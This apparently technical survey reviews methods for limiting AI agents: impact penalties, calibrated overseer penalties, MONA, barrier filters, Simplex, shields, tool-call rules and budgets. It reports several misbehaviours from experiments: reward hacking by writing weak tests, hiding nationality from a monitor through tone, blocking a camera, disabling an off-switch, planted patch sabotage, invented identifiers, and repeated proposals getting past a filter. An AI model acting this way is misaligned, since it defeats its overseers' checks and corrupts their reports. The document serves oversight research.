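| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward and puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed harm |

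With the starting state as its baseline, the server agent might block other engineers' updates. Stepwise inaction is the best of the three baselines, and both teams reduce its weakness by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action. But doing nothing never incurs a penalty under this baseline, so an agent could abandon a database move halfway and lose no reward for the damage.

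Turner and colleagues penalize increases in the agent's ability as well as decreases. If the agent is about to be shut down, disabling the off-switch increases what it can achieve later, so a penalty on decreases alone would allow it. In their tests, the full method with a perfect model of the world had no side effects in any of the five grid worlds. The version that penalized only decreases disabled the off-switch, and so did a version that learned by trial and error without simulating the future.

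### Adjusting the penalty by feedback

Two obstacles keep these penalties from being useful for a language-model agent. Nobody can list the states of a company's servers or calculate the agent's ability to achieve each goal, and nobody knows what λ should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjust λ while the agent works. The designer supplies a safe baseline action, such as handing the decision to a person. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

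usefulness − λ × Σ|overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline|

After each action, the program observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action did harm, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

This is the same kind of integral rule as the one for penalising harm during training, with the target rate α as the set point and η as the gain. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one.

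Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss after t + 1 actions. If λ starts at λ₀, and the agent always chooses the baseline once λ reaches some level L, then

average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

With L at 0.9, λ₀ at 0 and η at 0.3, the average can exceed the target by 4 percentage points after 100 actions and by 1 point after 400. If each loss takes up to 20 actions to discover, the delay can add up to 20 points to the excess after 100 actions. The proof holds whatever situations arise, but it requires the overseers to score every non-baseline action differently from the baseline. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the baseline, no value of λ will prevent it.

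The experimenters tested the method on 300 real software faults. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch, a medium one and a thorough one, and half the time they instructed it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, and the quick patch was the baseline.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Faults solved |
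|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The governor stayed close to its targets, but a strict target eliminated most of the benefit of thorough work. This may be partly because the formula penalizes a patch that the overseers consider better than the baseline as much as one they consider worse by the same amount.

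Performance fell less in a text adventure game where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could gain points by lying or stealing. A target of 15 percent reduced violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of points. A target of 5 percent reduced violations to 6.2 percent but also reduced the points from 54 to 39.5.

Feedback was fast and accurate in the patch experiment because the experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged, but a company might not discover a flaw for months. Overman and Bayati also warn that a governor on the average rate of harm is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

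### Planning one step ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. If the server agent makes the monitoring less frequent and later reports better uptime, training credits the first step with the later score. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that credit:

ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

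MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the result, of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The monitoring change would receive no reward unless the overseer saw a good reason for it.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code. The researchers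 ran each method ten times and gave both the same rewards for each step.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 under both ordinary training and MONA. The model with ordinary training still learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced this model's accuracy but had no effect on the MONA model. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

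The third setting was a grid world where the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected two points. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, the number of future steps that count towards the reward. As the horizon grew, the agent first failed the task, then did it properly, then blocked the camera. Noise in the approval meant that the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but at some horizon it still succeeded without cheating. A longer horizon does not always score better. In a small example they constructed, planning one step ahead earns 91 points and planning two steps ahead loses 91.

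The overseer has to judge a step without using its actual outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the copy's decision. The trained model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. A designer could easily make this mistake, because checking results normally makes a reward more accurate.

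MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA restricts the planning that training rewards, but a model that has acquired long-term goals in some other way may still pursue them. An agent trained with it would probably also miss moves like AlphaGo's 37th. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

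### Target ranges

Another way to discourage extreme plans is to give the agent a goal it can overshoot. If the server agent's goal is to keep spare capacity between 20 and 30 percent, a plan that reaches 80 percent fails, whereas a goal of maximizing spare capacity would always give the agent a reason to acquire another server. Control engineers work this way by default, and so do living things, which keep temperature and blood sugar within limits, a process biologists call homeostasis.

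Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, argue for homeostatic AI goals, in which too much of a quantity harms the goal itself, so the objective gives the agent a reason to stop. For goals without a natural upper limit, such as money, they recommend diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An agent with several such goals then does better by balancing them than by pursuing one to an extreme.

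Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could follow goals of this kind. In each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes then moved the level up or down. The model earned one point per unit consumed. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the allowed band "hysteresis", but engineers call this a dead band, because the penalty starts and stops at the same threshold.

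With one target, both models mostly kept the level close to it in ten runs each. With two independent targets, they often began well and then let one level grow out of control. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by 5 units at a time from step 31 on, with few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units per step. The level ended 10,978 units above its target of 100. By then the model was gaining at most 325 points per step and losing about 110,000, and it received both figures after every step.

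In a related test, the models had 10 units per step to divide between two goals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance helped, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models started copying the pattern of their own recent actions, but they did not test this. They also report examples instead of failure rates, and newer models may do better. The tests show that a target range in a prompt is not a governor. The model itself had to read the level, compare it with the target and choose the correction, so nothing outside the model could limit a bad one. Ordinary software could have blocked any consumption that would raise the level above the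 target range.

If the target range is narrower than the normal variation in the level, the agent will keep making corrections. Two target ranges may also be impossible to satisfy together. A target range limits what counts as success, but not how hard the agent plans to achieve it. An agent scored on the probability of staying within 20 to 30 percent all month might raise that probability from 99 to 99.9 percent by preventing other teams from releasing software, so it would still need a limit on side effects.

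### Feedback limits and fixed restrictions

Only some of these methods are governors in the full sense, with a measured variable that changes how strongly they act:

| Limit | What the designer supplies | What adjusts the limit | Tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Base distribution and q | Nothing | Three simulated games |
| Impact penalty with fixed λ | Baseline and auxiliary goals | Nothing | Grid worlds and a more complex game |
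| Calibrated penalty | Baseline action, overseers and target rate | The observed rate of harm | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5.4 models |
| MONA | Overseer's approval and horizon | Nothing | Gemini 1.5 Flash and a grid world |
| Target range | Range for each quantity | Nothing, though the agent corrects the level | Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini |

The calibrated penalty is the only one of the five with tests on language models from 2026, and in those tests the agent only chose among three finished patches instead of planning freely. Developers often choose the best of several sampled answers, which has the same ceiling as a quantilizer. But they rarely check that the base distribution is safe, and without that check the ceiling gives little assurance of safety.

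A fixed restriction works from the first decision, cannot oscillate, and needs no measurement of harm while the agent is running. But someone has to notice when it no longer fits. If operators pick up a bad habit, a quantilizer based on their plans will copy it at the same q until someone intervenes.

The calibrated penalty adapts to such changes. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20 to 80 percent partway through a test, the rate of flawed patches stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target. With a majority vote and an adjustable threshold, the rate went far above the target. But the penalty adapts by letting some harm through. In their experiments it starts at zero, so the agent ignores the overseers until something goes wrong.

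The choice therefore depends on whether the company can tolerate the first failure. It can tolerate restarts that occasionally interrupt a customer, so a governor can learn the right λ from those mistakes. Deleting the only copy of a database requires a restriction that already holds on the first attempt. The company can also combine the two approaches by setting a minimum λ that feedback may raise but never lower.

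## Limiting actions at the moment of execution

A limit on planning makes a harmful command less likely, but the agent may still issue one. The last place to stop such a command is between the agent and its tools, where a filter checks each action the agent proposes. The filter passes the action unchanged, alters it as little as possible, or replaces it with a fallback action.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a filter of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

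The system worked without any information about why the aircraft was diving. A filter needs only the state of the machine, the proposed action and a model of what happens next. Engineers can therefore verify it once and keep it when they replace the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guarantee fails if the real machine differs significantly from the model, and that engineers still need some confidence in the controller.

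### Barrier functions

A barrier function, as described earlier, is a number that falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. If h is that number, the filter allows an action only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − g) × h(now)

where g lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a slow robot is 10 metres from a wall, h is the gap in metres and g is 0.2. Each step may use up at most a fifth of the gap, so the gap may shrink to 8 metres, then 6.4, then 5.12. If the controller proposes to move 3 metres towards the wall on the first step, the filter cuts this to 2. A proposal to move 1 metre passes unchanged.

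The robot can never hit the wall under this rule. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves that after k steps, h is at least (1 − g)^k times its starting value, so h cannot become negative. According to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a smaller g keeps the system further from the edge. If the robot approaches as fast as the rule allows, it is still 1.07 metres from the wall after ten steps. It would be 1 centimetre away with g at 0.5 and 6 metres away with g at 0.05.

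When the robot can move in several directions, the filter picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. Suppose the controller proposes to move 3 metres north and 4 metres east, but the wall to the north limits the robot to 2 metres in that direction. The filter changes the action to 2 metres north and 4 metres east, which is 1 metre from the proposal, whereas stopping would be 5 metres from it. If there are several barriers, the action must satisfy all of them. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that the search for the nearest such action can be too slow for real-time control.

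The gap is a valid barrier only for a robot that can stop almost at once. A barrier function must leave at least one allowed action in every state where h is positive or zero, and the car in the earlier example, one metre from a wall at 50 kilometres per hour, has none. For a car, the designer can subtract the stopping distance from the gap:

h = gap − speed²/(2 × deceleration)

A car 10 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 metres per second and able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, has an h of 3.75 metres. Full braking reduces the gap and the stopping distance equally, so h stays at 3.75 metres and the car always has an allowed action.

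Few systems have such a convenient formula. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that constructing a valid barrier for a nonlinear system with limited controls is an open problem. They also warn that a filter that checks only one step ahead may reach a state where no action satisfies all its limits. A car with a wall in front and a truck close behind might have to brake to satisfy one barrier and keep its speed to satisfy the other.

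### The action governor

Nan Li and colleagues introduced the action governor in 2020 as an extension of the reference governor. It adjusts the action that comes out of a controller, whereas a reference governor adjusts the target that goes in. The governor therefore doesn't need to be redesigned when the controller changes or learns while it works. It also keeps a backup controller ready in case it finds no acceptable action.

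Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, give a general version. The designer first chooses a simple backup controller that steers the system towards a fixed target. The safe set consists of pairs of a state and a target that meet two requirements under every disturbance up to a known size:

- If the backup controller takes over and keeps that target, the system stays within its limits from then on.
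- The system returns to the safe set at some later time.

Designers usually require that the system never leave the safe set. Fang and colleagues let it leave and return, as long as it stays within the limits while outside the set. This lets the designer use a simpler set that needs less memory and computation.

An action is acceptable if it respects the limits at the current step and leads into the safe set under any disturbance. At each step, the governor looks for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. If there is none, the backup controller takes over. The system still stays within its limits because the last acceptable action led to a state from which the backup controller was safe. The proof requires only that an acceptable action exists at the first step.

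For a system with a finite number of states, a program can build the safe set by starting with pairs that are certainly safe, such as an object at rest at its target. It then adds any pair that respects the limits and from which the backup controller leads only to pairs already in the set, and repeats this step until it finds no more.

Fang and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated object moving along a line, with limits on its position, speed and control force. An extra force also pushed the object, and the governor was given only the maximum size of that force. From one starting point, an ordinary controller broke the limits unless the governor was added. A barrier filter also kept the object within its limits, but it was not guaranteed to find an acceptable action at every step.

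They then let a controller learn the pattern of the extra force while the governor checked its actions. The controller's average cost fell as it learned, it held the object closer to the target than the ordinary controller had, and it never broke a limit. For agents that learn by trial and error, they recommend subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the governor changes an action, so that the agent learns to stop proposing such actions. The results are encouraging, but the object had only two state variables, and the designers knew the largest possible disturbance, which nobody knows for a language-model agent.

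### Simplex

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between two complete controllers, a complex one that does the work and a simple, verified one that stands by. The module only has to determine whether the simple controller could still recover the system after a command, not whether the command is a good one. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

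The decision module therefore has to switch early. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. If the module checks the car every half second, the car covers 10 metres between checks. A module that waits until the wall is 25 metres away may find the car at 26 metres on one check and at 16 on the next, too late to stop. It has to switch once the car is within 35 metres, or earlier if the complex controller might accelerate the car. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the set of recoverable states by the furthest the state can move in one step.

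Switching to the simple controller too early wastes the complex controller's abilities. Engineers can usually prove recovery from only some of the states that the simple controller can actually recover from, so the module often intervenes unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem by preparing several backup controllers and calculating in advance where each one works under different conditions. They tested the method on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned to follow a path by imitation. The module kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

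A designer could also blend the two controllers, giving the simple one more weight near the edge of the safe set. Blending makes the movements smoother, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands leads straight into the post.

### Shields

A shield enforces a rule written in formal logic. The rule can cover the order and timing of actions as well as the present state. The designer supplies the rule and a model of what each action can lead to. A program marks every state that breaks the rule, then keeps marking states in which every available action could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

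Suppose a server that goes offline must be back within three minutes, a restart takes two minutes, and the agent acts once a minute. A server that has been offline for two minutes has not yet broken the rule. But if no restart has begun, the server cannot be back until the fourth minute, so the program marks that state. After one minute offline, the shield therefore allows the agent only to restart the server.

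Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning, so that an agent can explore without taking unsafe actions. A shield is only as accurate as its model. Each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts give more than a billion.

### Governors that reason about norms

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after Watt's device. It would check each proposed use of lethal force against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot could fire only if no constraint forbade it and at least one required it. The governor would also estimate the harm to civilians and look for a weapon or aiming point that reduced it. These checks depend on the robot's perception, so they could fail to protect a civilian whom the robot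 had mistaken for a combatant.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a governor that weighs reasons against each other. A moral module lists the kinds of action permissible in the situation. The agent chooses a specific action, and a guard blocks it unless it belongs to a permitted kind.

One example is an AI therapist whose patient announces a plan to go to the park and hurt himself. The moral module contains a reason to protect private data, including the patient's location, so the agent does nothing. A human overseer objects that the agent should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy. In a later version, the patient also asks the agent not to intervene. The module contains a reason to respect patients' wishes, but nobody has ranked it against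 reporting danger, so the module permits both courses and leaves the choice to the agent. If the agent decides to report the danger by telephone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

This design makes the reasons for a decision visible, so people can dispute and correct them. But in the example the correction comes only after the agent has failed to help, and the hardest choice goes back to the agent that the governor is supposed to limit. The guard also has to classify specific actions, for example as "reporting the danger" or not, and Jahn and colleagues concede that this check may be "probabilistic at best". They have two trial implementations and plan a full evaluation.

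### Rules on tool calls

Most filters for language-model agents are simpler. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives three typical rules: refuse payments above a set amount, allow only the tools listed for the task, and ask the user before deleting anything. Rules like these check the pending call and at most one flag from earlier in the session.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes AgentSpec, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, and GuardAgent, in which a second agent writes and runs code to check the first. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks a whole sequence of calls, for example that the agent searched before it answered and that everything named in the answer appears in a tool's result. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies a plan in advance and enforces the rules while the agent carries it out. Its developers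 needed a few hours to formalise the policies for each benchmark, and spent most of that time reading the policies and checking the generated rules.

Simple rules can help an agent succeed as well as keep it safe. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied simulated airline bookings in which the tools carried out any correctly formatted command, even one that the airline's policy forbade. When a small model, GPT-4o mini, failed, 78 percent of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. They added four short programs, called gates, that checked certain commands against the database before allowing them to run. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that test.

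One gate produced nearly all of the improvement by blocking 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another gate, for baggage, was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Reddy and colleagues also designed the gates to let a command through if a gate crashed. This avoids unnecessary blocks, but it would be a poor choice for a command that can destroy a database. The gates didn't help in a shop simulation whose tools already enforced the policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested its own gates and found no significant effect. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the task and the quality of each rule.

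A second language model can act as the filter when nobody has written exact rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax*, using two small models on airline and shop tasks. The filter caught up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, but the agent completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. It also used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In the shop tasks, the most common violation was inventing an identifier. When one customer declined to share personal details, an agent without a filter looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest an exact rule that rejects any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result.

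Without any filter, the same models completed only 0 to 2.6 percent of tasks correctly and within the rules, so the filter left this rate unchanged or raised it slightly. The experiment shows that a filter can't make a weak agent competent. The original figures don't support the claim in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) that the low completion rate is evidence that blocking actions makes agents fail.

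Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. They found no system that was rigorous, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning of its rules and still useful. The main gaps were:

- **Whole tasks.** Checks during a run cover the next action or a short sequence. Verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task may need hundreds.
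- **Correct rules.** In one test, GPT-4o translated plain descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The result was grammatical 96 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 25 percent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34 percent.
- **Safe alternatives.** Most systems only block an action or abort the task. The exception was Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 84 to 100 percent and its task score from 66 to 71 percent.
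- **Genuine identifiers.** None of the seven systems they compared fully checked whether the account numbers and credentials in a call were real.

The evidence for the successes is also weak. Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because each rested on one or two studies in a narrow setting. When they repeated their search, they found ten earlier papers they should have included, among them the GuardAgent paper, so the gaps they report may be somewhat smaller than they appear.

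### When the guarantee becomes an estimate

A rule on a tool call can be exact if it depends only on facts that software can look up. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the lie does not affect the gate's decision. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, whereas agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

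Like reference governors, barrier functions, action governors, Simplex and shields need to predict the next state, and they lose their guarantee when no equation supplies that prediction. If a language-model agent proposes to run a script, the next state depends on everything the script does, and nobody has a formula for how far the resulting transcript is from disaster. A designer can train a model to estimate that distance or the probability of harm, but the model's errors then become errors in the filter.

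Small errors matter because an agent takes many actions. Suppose a filter allows any call with an estimated risk of up to 1 percent. Even if every estimate is correct, 100 independent calls at that limit have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one harmful event. To keep the risk of the whole task to about 1 percent, the designer would have to limit the risk of each call to 0.01 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is that low would take about 30,000 test calls without a harmful event. The test calls would also have to resemble the calls the agent will make in use, and an attacker can prevent that.

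The designer can make actions easier to predict by limiting what the agent's tools can do. A general command line makes prediction nearly impossible, but a tool that only restarts a named server has a few known results. The filter can then use exact predictions for that tool, and the designer needs estimates only for the other tools.

### Deadlock and chattering

A filter can keep an agent safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar 10 metres away, and its controller always proposes to move straight towards the goal. With g at 0.2, the filter allows steps of 2 metres, then 1.6, then 1.28, so the robot keeps approaching the pillar but never goes around it. The robot could safely turn aside at any time, but the filter selects the allowed action closest to the proposed one, which is a shorter step forwards. Engineers call this deadlock.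 A small push sideways would get the robot around a pillar, but it would need a new route from its planner to leave a dead end.

Language-model agents get stuck in a similar way. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Sah and colleagues found 28 runs in which the filter rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason. Their software then accepted the latest proposal so that the run could continue, but only one of the 28 runs succeeded. This was reasonable in a simulation that counted the resulting violations, but on real servers it would let an agent get a forbidden command through by repeating it. After a set number of rejections, the filter should switch to a fallback action, such as handing the task to a person. It can also prevent some deadlocks by stating which rule the agent broke and what it may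 do instead.

Chattering is rapid switching at the edge of the safe set. Jäger and colleagues explain that small changes in the state can turn a barrier filter's limit on and off repeatedly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its motors. In a Simplex system, the complex controller may drive the machine to the edge, the simple one pull it back, and the complex one drive it out again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this with a dwell time, a period for which the simple controller must stay in charge. If the decision module checks ten times a second, a dwell time of two seconds limits the simple controller to taking over at most once every two seconds, when it could otherwise do so five times a second. The dwell time must delay only the return to the complex controller, because delaying the switch to the simple one could make recovery impossible.

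A filter based on risk estimates can chatter even when the agent's actions hardly differ. An agent that moves customer records in batches might get approval for the first batch at an estimated risk of 0.9 percent, a refusal for the second at 1.1 percent and approval for the third at 0.9 percent. The records would then be split between two databases. Hysteresis would help, for example by blocking further batches after a refusal until the estimate fell below 0.5 percent. The designer would still have to make sure that the agent could safely pause between batches.

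## Limiting compute, money and rate of activity

Even if a filter approves every command an agent issues, the agent can do damage by issuing too many. Restarting a server once is usually harmless, but restarting it every minute for a week is not. Resource governors limit quantities such as model calls, money, memory and running time. They are the easiest governors to specify because software can measure these quantities exactly. For example, a gateway can count an agent's calls each hour without estimating their risk, and nothing the agent reads or writes can change the count.

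However, the count is a poor measure of harm. Deleting the only copy of a database takes one cheap call, while a harmless research task may take thousands. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an operating layer for agents, states that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but does not authorise any of it. A resource governor mainly limits the number of chances to do harm. In the earlier example of 100 calls, each with a 1 percent risk, a limit of 20 calls would lower the chance of a harmful event from 63 to 18 percent.

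### Caps, token buckets and throttles

A hard cap stops all work beyond a fixed total. An hourly cap doesn't control the pace within the hour, so a cap of 140 calls lets an agent make all 140 in one second. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can make 140 calls just before eleven o'clock and another 140 just after.

A token bucket limits both the size of a burst of calls and their long-run rate. Each token is a permit to make one call, not a piece of text. Software adds tokens to the bucket at a steady rate until it is full, and each call uses one. When the bucket is empty, calls have to wait. If the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 2 a minute, an agent that starts with a full bucket can make 20 calls at once and then one every 30 seconds. In t minutes it can make at most 20 + 2t calls, or 140 in an hour.

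| Time since the start | Most calls with the bucket | Most calls with a cap of 140 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 140 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 140 |
| 1 hour | 140 | 140 |
| 24 hours | 2,900 | 3,360 |

The designer can choose the bucket's limits by asking how many wrong calls the company could survive before somebody reacted. If an engineer needs ten minutes to notice a fault, this bucket allows up to 40 wrong calls in that time. The limits also slow the agent in a real emergency, so an outage that required 200 restarts would take it an hour and a half.

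A throttle is a governor because it slows the agent more as its use rises, whereas a hard cap only allows calls or blocks them. For example, whenever the agent is ahead of an even pace, the gateway could make it wait before its next call for the time left divided by the number of calls left. An agent that has used 120 of its 140 hourly calls in the first half hour would have to wait 90 seconds.

### A budget the agent can see

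The designer can also show the agent its budget so that the agent can plan around it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had left, with brief advice on using them. Without the count, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6 percent of a set of hard questions correctly. It was allowed 100 searches per question but used about 14 on average, because it often stopped early. With the count, it answered 14.6 percent correctly under the same limit. With the count and a limit of 10 searches, it answered 12.8 percent correctly and cost 31 percent less than the agent with no count and a limit of 100.

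Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, found no such benefit when agents repaired short programs under a token cap that allowed about two attempts. They compared telling agents the cap with giving them a neutral sentence of similar length, which said that the task was one of a batch.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, apart from a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% | 13,720 |
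| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget announced | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap itself made a large difference. Nabi and colleagues found that announcing it helped slightly less than a neutral sentence did. A countdown after every turn also did no better than a neutral message.

Liu and colleagues' main comparison was with an agent that received no extra text, so some of their gain may come from the added text and advice. The tasks also differ. A search agent has many choices about what to look up next and can count its remaining searches, whereas an agent with two attempts at a repair has little to plan and can't easily count its own tokens. Nabi and colleagues tested only small open models, and stronger ones may make better use of the information, though ability doesn't reliably predict this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026)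 asked five frontier agents to predict how much more of their budget a task would need, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness.

A model that can see its budget may still exceed it, so the limit must also be enforced. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites evidence that language models often exceed a token budget stated in the prompt when it is tight. Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, but the documentation calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The budget is meant to let the model finish gracefully, and the model may exceed it to complete an action that would be worse to interrupt. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop early. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget and setting the initial budget near the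 99th percentile.

### Budgets in agent products

Several agent products now include budgets. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates Anthropic's enforced cap on the cost of a session. An agent doing market research under a 10-cent cap stopped at 12 cents because the software checks the total only between requests to the model. The agent's files and conversation stayed intact. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

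Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time for its agent software. Working time excludes time the agent spends waiting for its user. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the company's coding agent can pursue a goal until it succeeds, the user stops it, it reaches a budget limit or it needs the user's help. Willison (2026) notes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn, including one for the budget limit.

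| Budget | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic session budget | Cost of one session, including its subagents | The session pauses until somebody raises or removes the cap |
| Anthropic task budget | Tokens in one task | The model is supposed to wrap up, but nothing forces it to |
| Docker Agent budget | Money, tokens or working time | The run ends, with no offer to continue |
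| Codex goal | Tokens spent on one goal | The agent stops pursuing the goal |

### Memory and processor time

An agent spends money and tokens steadily but uses a computer in bursts. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 144 software tasks carried out by the coding agent Claude Code, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. On average, the agent used only 13 percent of one processor core with Haiku and 8 percent with GLM. Memory was the bottleneck, staying near 185 megabytes (MB) while the model was reasoning, then rising to between 500 MB and 2 gigabytes (GB) for a second or two when the agent ran tests or installed software. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB.

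Past resource use was a poor guide to future use. One task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs, and the agent solved it differently each time. In 85 percent of tasks with Haiku and 97 percent with GLM, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. One agent did so 56 times. Repeated runs could leave up to 502 MB of memory occupied.

Cloud companies usually set one memory limit for each container, the isolated environment in which an agent and its tools run. Zheng and colleagues explain that this suits agents badly because a limit set at peak use leaves over 90 percent of the memory idle most of the time, while a limit set at average use makes the operating system kill processes during a burst. That can destroy everything the agent has in its context. Restarting is slow, and the agent may take a different route the second time. A separate monitoring program takes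 tens of milliseconds to respond, and at the fastest rise they recorded, 3 GB a second, memory would grow by another 150 MB in 50 milliseconds.

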